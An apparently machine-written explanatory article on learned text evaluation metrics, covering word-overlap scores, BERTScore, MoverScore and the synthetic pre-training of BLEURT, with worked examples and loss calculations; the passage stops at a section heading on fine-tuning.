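# Learned text evaluation metrics pretrained on synthetic data: BLEURT, FrugalScore and their successors

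## Text metrics up to 2019: word overlap, BERTScore, MoverScore and models trained on ratings

A text evaluation metric is a procedure that scores machine-written text. People who build systems for translation, summarization or image captioning use these scores to compare two versions of a system, choose among rival systems, and decide when to stop training. Human readers judge text better than any formula, but their judgements cost money and take days to collect, while a developer may want a score after every pass through the training data.

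Most metrics are reference-based, meaning they score how well a machine-written text (the candidate) matches a human-written standard (the reference). The oldest apply a fixed formula to the words the two texts share. A learned metric replaces the formula with a model trained on scored examples. Human ratings are scarce, so two projects turned to artificial examples. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) trained a language model on millions of altered sentence pairs before training it on human ratings. *FrugalScore* (Kamal Eddine, Shang and colleagues, 2021) trained very small models to reproduce the scores of bigger, slower metrics. Both projects started from the metrics available in 2019 and the yearly contest in which researchers compared them.

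### Agreement with human ratings

There is no true score to check a metric against, so researchers compare its scores with human ratings. The main venue for this is the metrics task of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. Its organizers collect human ratings of the output from that year's translation competition and invite research groups to score the same output automatically. *Results of the WMT18 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Bojar and Graham, 2018) covers 149 translation systems, 14 language pairs and ten competing metrics, all on news text.

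The human ratings in that round are direct assessments (DA). An assessor reads the reference next to one candidate and marks, on a sliding scale from 0 to 100, how adequately the candidate expresses the reference's meaning. This task is similar to the metric's, which also compares a candidate with a reference and doesn't use the source sentence. Assessors therefore need to know only the target language. Some are more generous than others, so the organizers standardize the marks by subtracting each person's average and dividing by that person's standard deviation.

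Agreement can then mean two things. At the system level, the organizers average the human marks for each translation system, set those averages beside the metric's score for the same systems, and compute the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. At the segment level (a segment is usually one sentence) they compare scores for individual translations. That takes many more ratings. In 2017 the organizers had at least 15 for each translation and could use Pearson there too. In 2018 they fell short, so Ma and colleagues turned the marks into pairwise comparisons. They took two translations of the same source sentence, kept the pair only if the human marks were more than 25 points apart, and checked whether the metric put the two in the same order. The resulting figure, which goes by the name DARR, is

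$$\tau = \frac{|\text{Concordant}| - |\text{Discordant}|}{|\text{Concordant}| + |\text{Discordant}|}$$

where the concordant pairs are those on which metric and people agree. Ordinary Kendall correlation has the same form without the 25-point filter.

Suppose four translations of one sentence have human marks of 90, 70, 60 and 30, and a metric gives them 0.80, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65. The filter removes two of the six pairs, 90 with 70 and 70 with 60. The metric puts three of the remaining four in the human order and reverses one, so DARR is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Kendall correlation over all six pairs is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. In 2018 the filter cut the English to Turkish pairs from 4,750 to 1,358 and the German to English pairs from 192,702 to 77,811. It is this strict because human marks are noisy, and a gap of ten points may reflect the assessors more than the translations. If a metric gives equal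 scores to two translations that people separated, it counts as wrong on that pair.

DARR is the share of pairs that a metric puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A DARR of 0.37 therefore means that the metric agrees with people on about 68.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. No metric that existed in 2019 did better than that on the 2018 data for translation into English, according to averages that Sellam and colleagues later computed.

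System-level figures make metrics look much better. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) report in *BERTScore* that the word-overlap metric BLEU had a Pearson correlation of 0.971 with human judgement on German-to-English systems in 2018, while its segment-level figure was 0.415. Averaging over thousands of sentences cancels many errors, and a competition also tends to include some systems so bad that any metric can rank them last. Figures from different rounds are also hard to compare, because the organizers kept changing the measure. WMT (2016) shows that the main system-level measure was Spearman's rank correlation up to 2013 and Pearson's correlation after that. WMT's *Shared Task* (2021) listed agreement with direct assessment as a secondary evaluation.

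### Counting shared words

BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004) both count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate. BLEU measures precision with three adjustments. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so repeating a correct word doesn't raise the score. BLEU also sums the counts over the whole test set before dividing, and a brevity penalty lowers the score of very short output, which could otherwise reach high precision with only a few words. The usual version takes the geometric mean of the precisions for runs of one to four words, and a smoothed variant, sentence BLEU, scores single sentences. ROUGE, the standard for summaries, mainly measures recall, most often for single words and pairs. Its variant ROUGE-L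 uses the longest sequence of words the two texts have in common.

These counts fail on paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues give the reference *people like foreign cars* and two candidates, *people like visiting places abroad* and *consumers prefer imported cars*. The first candidate shares two of its five words and one of its four word pairs with the reference. The second means the same as the reference but shares only one of its four words, *cars*, and no word pairs, so BLEU ranks it lower. BLEU can also miss changes in word order that alter the meaning. If a system turns *A because B* into *B because A*, and A and B are long phrases, nearly every short run of words survives and BLEU hardly changes, although cause and effect are reversed.

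To account for paraphrases, METEOR, another older metric, also accepts matches between word stems, between synonyms from a lexicon, and between phrases from a paraphrase table. A later version, METEOR++, did better than sentence BLEU on the 2017 translation data, with an average segment-level Pearson correlation of 0.610 against 0.481, according to *MoverScore* (Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, 2019). But each language needs its own set of these resources, and only five languages had the full set.

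### BERT, and two ways to use it

BERT, a neural network that Google researchers released in 2018, processes a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers recomputes the vector for every token from the vectors of all the tokens around it. The researchers trained the network by hiding some of the words in a large body of ordinary text and adjusting the parameters until it could fill the gaps well. This stage uses no human labels. A token's final vector depends on its sentence, so *bank* has one vector next to *river* and another next to *loan*, whereas older word vectors such as word2vec give *bank* the same vector everywhere.

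A metric can use BERT in two ways. The simpler one, used by BERTScore and MoverScore, is to leave the network unchanged and compare its token vectors for the reference and the candidate by a fixed rule.

The other way is to train the network itself as a judge. BERT places a special classification token, CLS for short, in front of its input, and the vector that comes out at that position can stand for the input as a whole. One feeds in the reference and the candidate together, takes the CLS vector *v*, and adds a single linear layer on top:

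$$\hat{y} = Wv + b$$

Here ŷ is the predicted rating, and *W* and *b* are numbers to learn. Training adjusts them and BERT's own parameters to minimize the squared difference between ŷ and the human rating, a process called fine-tuning. The two texts go in together, so every layer can relate words in one to words in the other, and the model learns from the ratings how to compare them. BERT has many parameters to adjust. Its larger public version has 24 layers and uses vectors of 1,024 numbers, while the smaller has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768.

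### BERTScore: each token to its nearest match

BERTScore keeps the old notions of precision and recall and swaps exact matches for similarity between vectors. Write *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on for the token vectors of the reference, and *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on for those of the candidate, all scaled to length 1, so that the inner product of two vectors is their cosine similarity. Then

$$P = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\, r_i^{\top}c_j \qquad R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\, r_i^{\top}c_j \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

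To compute precision, the metric matches each candidate token to the most similar reference token and averages the similarities. To compute recall, it matches each reference token to the most similar candidate token instead. The matching is greedy, meaning each token is matched independently, so several tokens can share the same match. The metric can also weight each token by its inverse document frequency (IDF), which is high for rare words and low for words like *the*. Zhang and colleagues found that this weighting helped on image captions but made little consistent difference on translation.

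BERTScore takes its vectors from a layer somewhat below the network's last, because agreement with human ratings drops at the last layer. Zhang and colleagues picked the layer with the help of the 2016 WMT ratings, choosing the 18th of 24 for BERT's larger version and the 17th of 24 for RoBERTa, a retrained and stronger relative of BERT. BERTScore uses human ratings only for this choice. Raw scores crowd together near the top of the scale, so Zhang and colleagues scored a million pairs of random, unrelated sentences, took the average as a baseline *b*, and rescaled each score to (score − *b*)/(1 − *b*). This spreads the scores out without changing any ranking. One English-to-German system had a raw F1 of 0.867 and a rescaled F1 of 0.656, which implies that unrelated sentences average about 0.61 in that setting.

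On the 2018 WMT data, BERTScore's F1 raised the segment-level correlation with human ratings from BLEU's 0.415 to 0.550 for German to English and from 0.233 to 0.404 for Czech to English. The gain was smaller when the metrics were used to pick the best system. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 systems at random from a pool of 10,000 hybrids, made by the WMT organizers by mixing sentences from pairs of real systems, and recorded how often each metric and the human raters chose the same best system. For German to English, BERTScore agreed with the raters 82% of the time and BLEU 80%. For Czech to English, the rates were only 17.5% and 13%, which is a reason for caution when either metric shows a small difference between two good systems.

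BERTScore is weak at judging facts. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English pairs by human score and again by BERTScore. One candidate mentioned a lack of knowledge of English where the reference had German. It ranked 558th by human score but 131st by BERTScore. Language names occur in similar contexts, so their vectors lie close together. BERTScore can also penalize a correct paraphrase. A candidate that gave a man's height as 1.80 metres, where the reference had 5 feet 11, ranked 124th by human score but 551st by BERTScore.

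### MoverScore: the least cost of moving one text onto the other

MoverScore starts from much the same vectors and asks how much work it would take to turn the candidate into the reference. Each word carries a weight, and the weights in each text add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues set them in proportion to IDF. The cost of moving weight from candidate word *i* to reference word *j* is the Euclidean distance between their vectors, $C_{ij} = \lVert c_i - r_j \rVert$. A flow table *F* records how much weight travels from each candidate word to each reference word, and the metric is the cost of the cheapest table:

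$$\min_{F \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}F_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j F_{ij} = f_i, \quad \sum_i F_{ij} = g_j$$

The constraints require the total flow out of each candidate word to equal its weight *f*ᵢ and the total flow into each reference word to equal its weight *g*ⱼ. This is an optimal transport problem. The result is a distance, so lower means closer, and its sign must be reversed before it is compared with human ratings.

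A toy example shows what the constraints do. The reference is *the cat sat* and the candidate is *cat cat cat*. Ignoring context, we assume that *cat* has similarity 1 with itself and that any two different words have similarity 0.2. In BERTScore, every candidate word matches the reference's *cat* perfectly, so precision is 1.00. In the other direction, *cat* has a perfect match, but the best similarity for *the* and *sat* is 0.2, so recall is 1.4/3 = 0.467 and F1 is 0.636. For the transport cost, each word has a weight of one third. Two unit vectors with similarity 0.2 are √(2 − 2 × 0.2) = 1.265 apart. The reference's *cat* can receive only one third of the total weight, at distance 0, and the other two thirds must move to *the* and *sat*, so the transport cost is 2/3 × 1.265 = 0.843.

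The two metrics differ in how they handle repeated matches to the same reference word. BERTScore's greedy matching pairs all three copies of *cat* with the same word in the reference, so precision alone is perfect. BLEU lets each reference word match only once, which would have given a single-word precision of one third. BERTScore dropped that rule and, in this example, relies on recall to detect the missing words. The transport calculation keeps a form of the rule. The difference between the metrics is larger when recall cannot help. With the same reference and the candidate *the cat sat sat sat*, every word in either text has a perfect match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1.00. The transport cost, with equal weights, is 0.337, because the surplus weight on *sat* has to move to other words. With real BERT vectors the contrast is softer, since each repetition has a different context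 and therefore a somewhat different vector.

Zhao and colleagues prove that BERTScore's precision and recall are a kind of mover distance with an unoptimized flow. In effect, greedy matching keeps the constraint on one text and drops it on the other. They describe BERTScore's alignments as one-to-one, but the formula does not guarantee this, as the example with three cats shows.

The constraint appears to matter little for real translations. Zhao and colleagues' best version of MoverScore had an average Pearson correlation of 0.743 on the 2017 segment-level data, against 0.719 for BERTScore. But that version also used a BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other, and it combined the vectors of BERT's last five layers. When they ran transport and greedy matching on the same single layer, the results differed by at most 0.005 on the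 four language pairs they list. Zhang and colleagues gave BERTScore all of MoverScore's improvements, and BERTScore came out ahead on four of seven language pairs and MoverScore on three, by margins of less than 0.01. BERT's vectors account for most of the success of both metrics. With word2vec in place of BERT, the same transport calculation reached only 0.471, slightly below sentence BLEU.

### Where the expense lies

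BERTScore and MoverScore both run a large network over every candidate and every reference. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million parameters and the larger RoBERTa has 355 million. Kamal Eddine and colleagues mention a BERTScore variant with 900 million parameters that would not fit on their 12-gigabyte graphics card. Once the network has produced the vectors, BERTScore only has to compute a table of similarities and find the largest entry in each row and column, which takes a graphics card very little time. Zhang and colleagues timed BERTScore at 15.6 seconds on a test set of 2,998 sentences, against 5.4 seconds for a common BLEU program.

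MoverScore is also slower than BERTScore because it must solve a new transport problem for every pair of texts. For two 30-word sentences, the flow table has 900 unknowns and 60 constraints, and the running time of exact solvers grows roughly with the cube of the length. On summaries of a hundred words, this step takes most of the computing time, and Kamal Eddine and colleagues later measured MoverScore as many times slower than BERTScore on the same BERT model. MoverScore's advantage in accuracy came mostly from better vectors, so solving the transport problem adds rather little.

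### Metrics trained on ratings, and hybrids

BERTScore and MoverScore need no human ratings to produce a score. Other metrics, mostly from the WMT community, were trained on such ratings. BEER, from 2014, fits a linear model to features such as shared character sequences and word order. Blend, from 2017, combines the scores of 29 existing metrics by regression. RUSE, from 2018, trains a small neural network to predict the rating from sentence vectors produced by three existing models. ESIM, which entered the competition in 2019, adapts a neural network originally built to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

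Sellam and colleagues call such metrics fully learned and contrast them with hybrids like BERTScore and YiSi, which apply a handwritten matching rule to pretrained vectors. YiSi-1 closely resembles BERTScore: it matches words greedily by vector similarity, weights them by importance, and can add information from a parser about who did what to whom. The table shows the average agreement with human ratings that Sellam and colleagues computed for translation into English. The first column of figures is a segment-level Pearson correlation and the other two are DARR, so figures can be compared within a column but not across a row.

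| Metric | Trained on ratings | 2017 (Pearson) | 2018 (DARR) | 2019 (DARR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence BLEU | no | 0.475 | 0.232 | 0.223 |
| BEER | yes | 0.571 | – | – |
| RUSE | yes | – | 0.324 | – |
| ESIM | yes | – | – | 0.313 |
| YiSi-1 | no | – | 0.304 | 0.332 (with parser) |
| BERTScore with BERT | no | 0.732 | 0.357 | 0.321 |
| BERTScore with RoBERTa | no | 0.768 | 0.371 | 0.336 |

In the table, a fixed rule on good vectors beats every metric trained on ratings. This doesn't show that training on ratings is useless, because the metrics also differ in the quality of the vectors or models they build on. BEER has no pretrained vectors, and RUSE's sentence models are older than BERT. The ranking also depends on the measure. In 2019 ESIM trailed YiSi on DARR, but led by 0.316 to 0.304 on plain Kendall correlation, which keeps the close pairs.

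In principle, a trained metric has the advantage because, with enough ratings, it can learn preferences that a fixed rule can't, such as that raters penalise a wrong nationality more than an odd preposition, or that fluency matters more than accuracy for some purpose. In image captioning, for example, Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore's recall correlated with human judgements of captioning systems at 0.888 while its precision correlated at −0.105, apparently because people care whether a caption names the main objects and forgive the rest. A BERTScore user has to know this beforehand and choose recall. LEIC, a metric trained on the same collection of captions and given access to the images, reached 0.939 without anyone having to make that choice.

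Metrics trained on ratings are limited by the supply of ratings. Sellam and colleagues had 5,360 WMT records to train on for the 2017 test, 9,492 for 2018 and 147,691 for 2019, all from news translation. Ma and colleagues note that Blend improves as its training set grows, and that it had 9,280 training sentences for translation into English but 1,620 for English to Russian. Zhang and colleagues could not include RUSE in their comparison for translation out of English because no trained models were available. A hybrid metric needs only a pretrained network that covers the language, and multilingual BERT already covered 104 languages.

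### Drift

A trained metric works best when the texts it scores resemble those it was trained on. Evaluation routinely breaks this condition because metrics are meant to score systems built after the ratings were collected. Sellam and colleagues distinguish two ways the condition fails.

Metrics trained on ratings can face domain drift, a change in the kind of text they score. A model trained on news translation may have to score weather reports, hotel dialogues or encyclopedia entries. Zhang and colleagues showed how badly a trained model can fail when its material changes, although they tested paraphrase detection, not quality rating. They used pairs of questions from the website Quora, labeled for whether the two questions mean the same, and a second set with scrambled words, in which *flights from New York to Florida* became *flights from Florida to New York*. They measured the chance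 that a true paraphrase scores above a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. BERT fine-tuned on the Quora labels scored 0.963 on ordinary pairs but 0.351 on scrambled ones, because it had learned to treat shared words as a sign of shared meaning. BERTScore, which was trained on neither set, scored 0.761 on ordinary pairs and 0.685 on scrambled ones.

Metrics that follow fixed rules can also perform poorly when the domain changes. Zhao and colleagues tested their metric and several others on short utterances from dialogue systems that describe restaurants and hotels, and none reached a correlation of 0.3 with human ratings. They suspect that the vectors poorly represent names and numbers, which make up most of these utterances.

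The second kind, quality drift, occurs because translation systems improve from year to year. A model trained on ratings from 2015 may be unable to tell the best systems of 2019 apart. The low ratings in an old training set go to translations with garbled grammar and missing phrases, and a model can fit those ratings well by detecting such errors. Strong systems rarely make these errors, so the model has to judge kinds of differences that were rare in its training data.

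Even untrained metrics have some difficulty with strong output. Two good translations are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one, and every kind of metric agrees less with people when only strong output is left. Zhao and colleagues found that sentence BLEU, a word-overlap metric, correctly gave low scores to poor German-to-English translations but also gave them to many good ones that used different words from the reference. Learned metrics have the further problem of quality drift, because they have to extrapolate from weak output to strong. A developer in 2019 therefore had to choose between a trained metric, which could fit the ratings closely but might go wrong on next year's systems, and a hybrid, which was more stable but could not learn from the ratings. Sellam and colleagues wanted both the close fit and the stability, so they trained their metric on synthetic sentence pairs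 before training it on human ratings.

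## BLEURT, 2020: how the synthetic pairs are made and scored

BLEURT is a BERT model that takes a reference and a candidate together and outputs one number. The name stands for Bilingual Evaluation Understudy (BLEU) with Representations from Transformers, the family of neural networks that includes BERT. Sellam and colleagues started from the public version of BERT, trained it on millions of synthetic pairs to predict a set of automatic scores, and then fine-tuned it on human ratings.

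The middle stage, synthetic pre-training, sets BLEURT apart from earlier trained metrics. Sellam, Pu and colleagues (2020) later called it mid-training in *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English*, which avoids confusion with BERT's own pre-training. In *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT*, Sellam and Parikh (2020) put the largest public collection of human ratings at about 260,000. The synthetic stage supplies 25 times as many examples without annotators.

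### What the pairs should look like

Ideally, the synthetic pairs would resemble the pairs that the metric will later score, and the signals attached to them would agree with human raters. Sellam and colleagues could not ensure that resemblance, because the systems that BLEURT was meant to evaluate did not exist yet. They aimed for breadth instead and set three requirements. The references should be numerous and varied, so that the metric can handle many subjects and tasks. The candidates should differ from the references in many ways, including wording, grammar and meaning, to cover what future systems might produce. The signals should reflect those differences, since a model can't learn to detect a change that leaves all its training targets the same.

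Sellam and colleagues chose not to use existing large collections of related sentences, such as those used to train entailment models, because they may lack typical errors of text generators like omissions, repetitions and nonsensical substitutions. They altered sentences automatically instead, which takes few resources and can produce as many pairs as needed.

BLEURT takes 1.8 million Wikipedia segments as references and makes about 6.5 million altered versions of them. Wikipedia covers almost any topic, but nearly always in encyclopedic prose, so the synthetic data contains little that resembles dialogue or hotel reviews.

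### Three ways to alter a sentence

The table shows the kind of change each method makes to the sentence *Engineers repaired the old bridge before winter arrived*. The sentence and the outputs are invented.

| Method | Possible candidate | Errors it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Mask-filling, scattered | Engineers demolished the old bridge before winter ended | wrong words in a fluent sentence |
| Mask-filling, contiguous | Engineers repaired the old bridge in the 1990s | a wrong or invented phrase |
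| Back-translation | The engineers fixed the old bridge before winter came | harmless rewording, and real translation mistakes |
| Word dropping | Engineers demolished the old bridge | omissions, cut-off sentences, empty output |

**Mask-filling** uses BERT's original training in predicting missing tokens. The procedure replaces some tokens of the Wikipedia sentence with placeholders called masks, and BERT proposes new tokens to fill them. The masks either fall on random words across the sentence or cover a continuous span with a random start and length. A sentence gets at most 15 masks.

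Sellam and colleagues filled the gaps using beam search, which builds up a filling step by step and keeps the eight best partial fillings at each step. Running BERT once and taking the most likely token at each position would be simpler, but the choice for one gap couldn't depend on the choice for the next, and several neighbouring gaps might all receive the same common token, such as a comma. The filled sentence usually reads well but may mean something different from the original. BERT can also restore the original words, so some candidates are presumably very close to their references.

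**Back-translation** sends the sentence into another language and back with two translation models. With French as the intermediate language, *z* as the Wikipedia sentence and *z̃* as its altered version, the two steps are

$$z^*_{fr} = \arg\max_{z_{fr}} P_{en\to fr}(z_{fr} \mid z) \qquad \tilde z = \arg\max_{z_{en}} P_{fr\to en}(z_{en} \mid z^*_{fr})$$

The first model picks its most probable French translation of the sentence, and the second picks its most probable English translation of the French. Sellam and colleagues explain the method with French, but they produced the candidates with a model trained on English and German. They mainly wanted paraphrases, which keep the meaning but change the words. The translation models' mistakes are also useful, because they are a real system's errors and nobody had to design them.

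**Word dropping** deletes random words from a candidate produced by one of the other methods and leaves the reference whole. Pu, Chung and colleagues (2021) reused the recipe in *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* and describe the step as duplicating 30% of the data and dropping words from the copies. If the total of 6.5 million includes such copies, about 1.5 million candidates have words missing. Sellam and colleagues drew the number of deletions uniformly, up to the length of the sentence, so on average about half the words disappear and some candidates end up empty.

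This random deletion is much more severe than the omissions of a working translation system, so it gives the model examples of complete failure. It imitates a cut-off sentence only loosely, because the deleted words are scattered. In the table's last row, three of the candidate's eight words were deleted, and the chance that three random deletions remove exactly the last three words is one in 56.

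Sellam and colleagues list repetition among the errors that existing collections may lack, but none of the three methods repeats words on purpose, and the beam search suppresses one kind of repetition. BERTScore, one of the signals, can also fail to penalize repeated words, as the example with the extra copies of *sat* showed. BLEU and ROUGE are more likely to penalize them, but few of the pairs contain such errors.

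Google Research warns in its notes on the BLEURT code that WMT annotators' ratings of adequacy tend to follow fluency as well, and that the synthetic noise further blurs the distinction between the two. A candidate with half its words missing is both ungrammatical and incomplete, so a model can learn to give it a low score without separating the two faults.

### The nine signals

Sellam and colleagues then chose signals for the model to predict for each pair. They wanted signals that reflect many kinds of difference in wording and meaning and are quick enough to compute millions of times. Their nine prediction tasks together attach 15 numbers to each pair.

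| Task | Numbers per pair | Question it answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence BLEU | 1 | Do short runs of words match? | squared error |
| ROUGE | 3 (precision, recall, F) | How much of each text's wording is in the other? | squared error |
| BERTScore | 3 (precision, recall, F) | How close are the token vectors? | squared error |
| Back-translation likelihood (four tasks) | 4 | Would a round trip through French or German turn one text into the other? | squared error |
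| Entailment | 3 (entail, contradict, neutral) | Does the candidate follow from the reference? | cross-entropy |
| Back-translation flag | 1 | Did back-translation produce this pair, or did mask-filling? | cross-entropy |

BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore are computed with existing formulas, and BERTScore here uses the larger BERT model. Precision and recall are separate targets, so the model can distinguish a candidate that leaves something out, which lowers recall, from one that adds something, which lowers precision. An F score alone would fall in much the same way for both.

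The entailment signal comes from a second BERT model, fine-tuned on MNLI, which estimates the probabilities that the candidate follows from the reference, contradicts it, or does neither. This signal is the best suited to catching a single wrong word that reverses the meaning. *Engineers demolished the old bridge* shares most of its words with the reference, and its vectors are probably close to the reference's too, but the entailment model's training data includes contradictions of this sort.

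The entailment signal runs only from reference to candidate, so it can't detect omissions. *Engineers repaired the old bridge* follows from the longer sentence about winter, so a good entailment model will give it a high probability even though a clause is missing. ROUGE's recall falls to 5/8 here because three of the reference's eight words are absent. Neither signal would be a sound target alone, but a model trained to predict both must account for contradictions and missing content.

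The flag is probably useful even though it contains no score. Back-translation mostly preserves meaning and mask-filling often changes it, so the flag is a rough hint about whether the two sentences still mean the same thing.

### Deriving the back-translation likelihood

The four likelihood signals take the most work to compute. The idea is that if two English sentences mean the same, a translation system that goes from English to French and back should be fairly likely to turn one into the other. The signal estimates this probability. In principle it has to account for every French sentence that could serve as the halfway point:

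$$P(\tilde z \mid z) = \sum_{z_{fr}} P_{fr\to en}(\tilde z \mid z_{fr})\, P_{en\to fr}(z_{fr} \mid z)$$

Each term is the chance of translating the reference *z* into a particular French sentence, times the chance of translating that French sentence into the candidate *z̃*. There are far too many possible French sentences to add up, so Sellam and colleagues made two simplifications. They kept only the term for the best French translation, *z\**, and they treated its probability as 1. What remains is

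$$P(\tilde z \mid z) \approx P_{fr\to en}(\tilde z \mid z^*_{fr})$$

This takes one translation and one scoring pass. The final signal is the logarithm of this probability divided by the number of tokens in the candidate:

$$\tau_{en\text{-}fr,\ \tilde z \mid z} = \frac{\log P(\tilde z \mid z)}{|\tilde z|}$$

The division is necessary because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Without it, a faithful 40-token candidate would usually score lower than a poor five-token one.

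Of the two simplifications, leaving out terms makes the estimate too low, and setting the best translation's probability to 1 makes it too high. Suppose three French translations of a reference have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the return model translates them into the same five-token candidate with probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.001. The full sum is 0.0132, while the approximation gives 0.02. In natural logarithms per token, these are −0.87 and −0.78, a small difference.

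The approximation does worse when the reference is ambiguous. Suppose the reference is *He walked to the bank* and the candidate is *He walked to the riverside*. The forward model gives the French for a financial bank a probability of 0.55 and the French for a river bank 0.45, and the candidate has a probability of 0.0001 given the financial version and 0.2 given the river version. The full sum is 0.09, or −0.48 per token. The approximation uses only the financial version and gives 0.0001, or −1.84 per token, so a reasonable reading looks like a bad mismatch. Occasional errors of this size are probably tolerable with 6.5 million pairs and eight other tasks, but the signal still depends on a single translation.

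Swapping the two sentences gives the likelihood of the reference given the candidate. Computing both directions with French and with German gives four signals. The two directions complement each other much as precision and recall do. If the candidate lacks a clause, its French translation lacks it too, so the return model assigns the reference a lower likelihood.

Using two languages also guards against circular scoring. Back-translation through German picks the most probable English sentence as its candidate, so if the same German models compute the likelihood, the candidate gets close to the best possible score even when the round trip has introduced a mistake. The French models did not produce the candidate, so their likelihood is a more independent check.

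### Why MoverScore is not one of the signals

The BLEURT paper uses BERTScore both as a pretraining signal and as a baseline, and MoverScore only as a baseline. Sellam and colleagues ran MoverScore's published code on the 2017 translation data and reported results for five of the seven language pairs. The two missing pairs, Finnish and Latvian into English, are also the two on which Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce MoverScore's published figures.

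Sellam and colleagues give no reason for leaving MoverScore out of the signals, but their criteria suggest two. One is computing time. Kamal Eddine and colleagues later timed MoverScore and BERTScore on the smaller BERT model. On a set of summaries, MoverScore took 301 minutes and BERTScore three and a half. On translations, MoverScore took 64.5 minutes and BERTScore about two. The translation figures, which differ by a factor of about 30, are the closer guide for sentences from Wikipedia. Computing time can't be the whole explanation, though, because Kamal Eddine and colleagues went on to label millions of pairs with MoverScore for FrugalScore, mostly from sources other than Wikipedia.

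The stronger reason is that MoverScore would have added little new information to pretraining. Its lead over BERTScore came mostly from better vectors, partly those of a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI, and BLEURT already has a signal from such a model. Sellam and colleagues probably did not hold MoverScore out of pretraining to compare BLEURT against it, because they did not hold out BERTScore.

### From nine signals to one loss

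During synthetic pre-training, each task has its own linear layer, or head, on top of the CLS vector *v*. For a task *k* whose target *τ* is one or more scores, the prediction and the loss are

$$\hat\tau_k = W_k v + b_k \qquad \ell_k = \frac{\lVert \tau_k - \hat\tau_k \rVert^2}{|\tau_k|}$$

where |*τ*| is the number of scores in the target. The division keeps ROUGE, with three numbers, from counting three times as much as BLEU, with one. Sellam and colleagues also normalized all these targets before training. Otherwise the likelihoods, which are logarithms and can be far below zero, would produce much bigger errors than scores between 0 and 1.

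The entailment task and the flag use a classification loss. The head outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities *p* that add up to 1. The loss is the cross-entropy between these and the target probabilities:

$$\ell_k = -\sum_c \tau_{kc} \log p_{kc}$$

The total loss is a weighted sum over the nine tasks, averaged over all *M* synthetic pairs:

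$$\ell_{\text{pre-training}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{9} \gamma_k\, \ell_k(\tau_k^m, \hat\tau_k^m)$$

The weights *γ* set how much each task counts. Sellam and colleagues chose them by grid search, which means trying combinations from a fixed list of values and keeping the best. With nine separate weights and five possible values for each, there would be almost two million combinations, and testing each one means training a model. Sellam and colleagues therefore divided the tasks into three groups and gave all the tasks in a group the same weight. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore form one group, the four likelihoods another, and entailment and the flag the third. Five values for each group would make 125 combinations. They did not publish the weights they chose.

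The search judged each combination by BLEURT's agreement with people on a held-out part of the 2017 WMT training data, so human ratings influence the synthetic stage even though no synthetic pair has one. Because of the grouping, the search could not lower BLEU's weight without also lowering BERTScore's. This was a drawback, since Sellam and colleagues later removed signals one at a time and found BLEU and ROUGE harmful and BERTScore helpful.

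With the larger BERT, whose vectors have 1,024 numbers, the nine linear heads have about 16,400 parameters in total, while BERT has hundreds of millions. A linear layer can only use what the CLS vector already contains, so nearly all the learning has to happen inside BERT. To predict the 15 numbers well, BERT's layers must produce a vector that records which words match, whether the meaning survived and what is missing, and the next stage builds on this vector.

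### One pair, two losses

The last row of the table of altered sentences pairs the reference *Engineers repaired the old bridge before winter arrived* with the candidate *Engineers demolished the old bridge*, which mask-filling and then word dropping could produce. The overlap scores below are computed from the words. The other scores and the model's predictions are made up but plausible.

Four of the candidate's five words occur in the reference, so single-word ROUGE has a precision of 0.80. Four of the reference's eight words occur in the candidate, so recall is 0.50 and F is 0.615. Sentence BLEU is about 0.29 when smoothed by adding 1 to the counts for runs of two or more words, and the brevity penalty alone cuts it nearly in half. BERTScore might give a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.70 and an F of 0.79, because *demolished* and *repaired* have similar embeddings. The log-likelihood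 of the candidate under back-translation through French might be −4.0 per token, compared with about −0.6 for a good paraphrase. The entailment model might assign probabilities of 0.05 to entailment, 0.85 to contradiction and 0.10 to neutral. The back-translation flag is 0 because the candidate was made by mask-filling.

Suppose that partway through training the ROUGE head predicts 0.70, 0.65 and 0.665 for precision, recall and F. Without the normalization step, the loss is

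$$\ell_{\text{ROUGE}} = \frac{(0.80-0.70)^2 + (0.50-0.65)^2 + (0.615-0.665)^2}{3} = \frac{0.035}{3} \approx 0.012$$

The largest share comes from recall, where the model has underestimated how much the candidate leaves out.

For entailment, suppose the head outputs logits of 0, 0.916 and 0.405. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, so the model leans toward contradiction but not firmly enough. The loss is

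$$\ell_{\text{entail}} = -(0.05 \ln 0.20 + 0.85 \ln 0.50 + 0.10 \ln 0.30) \approx 0.79$$

The cross-entropy on this pair can't fall below 0.52, even with a perfect prediction of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, because the target itself is uncertain. Training can therefore reduce the loss by only about 0.27.

The two losses differ by a factor of almost 70, which is one reason the weights matter. With equal weights, the entailment loss would dominate the sum for this pair. With a weight of 1 for ROUGE and 0.1 for entailment, the two would contribute 0.012 and 0.079. Normalizing the ROUGE targets would narrow the gap further, since normalization typically stretches scores that cover only a small range. Training adjusts the heads and BERT's parameters to reduce the weighted sum of all nine losses, averaged over a batch of 32 pairs.

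### Fine-tuning and the schedule

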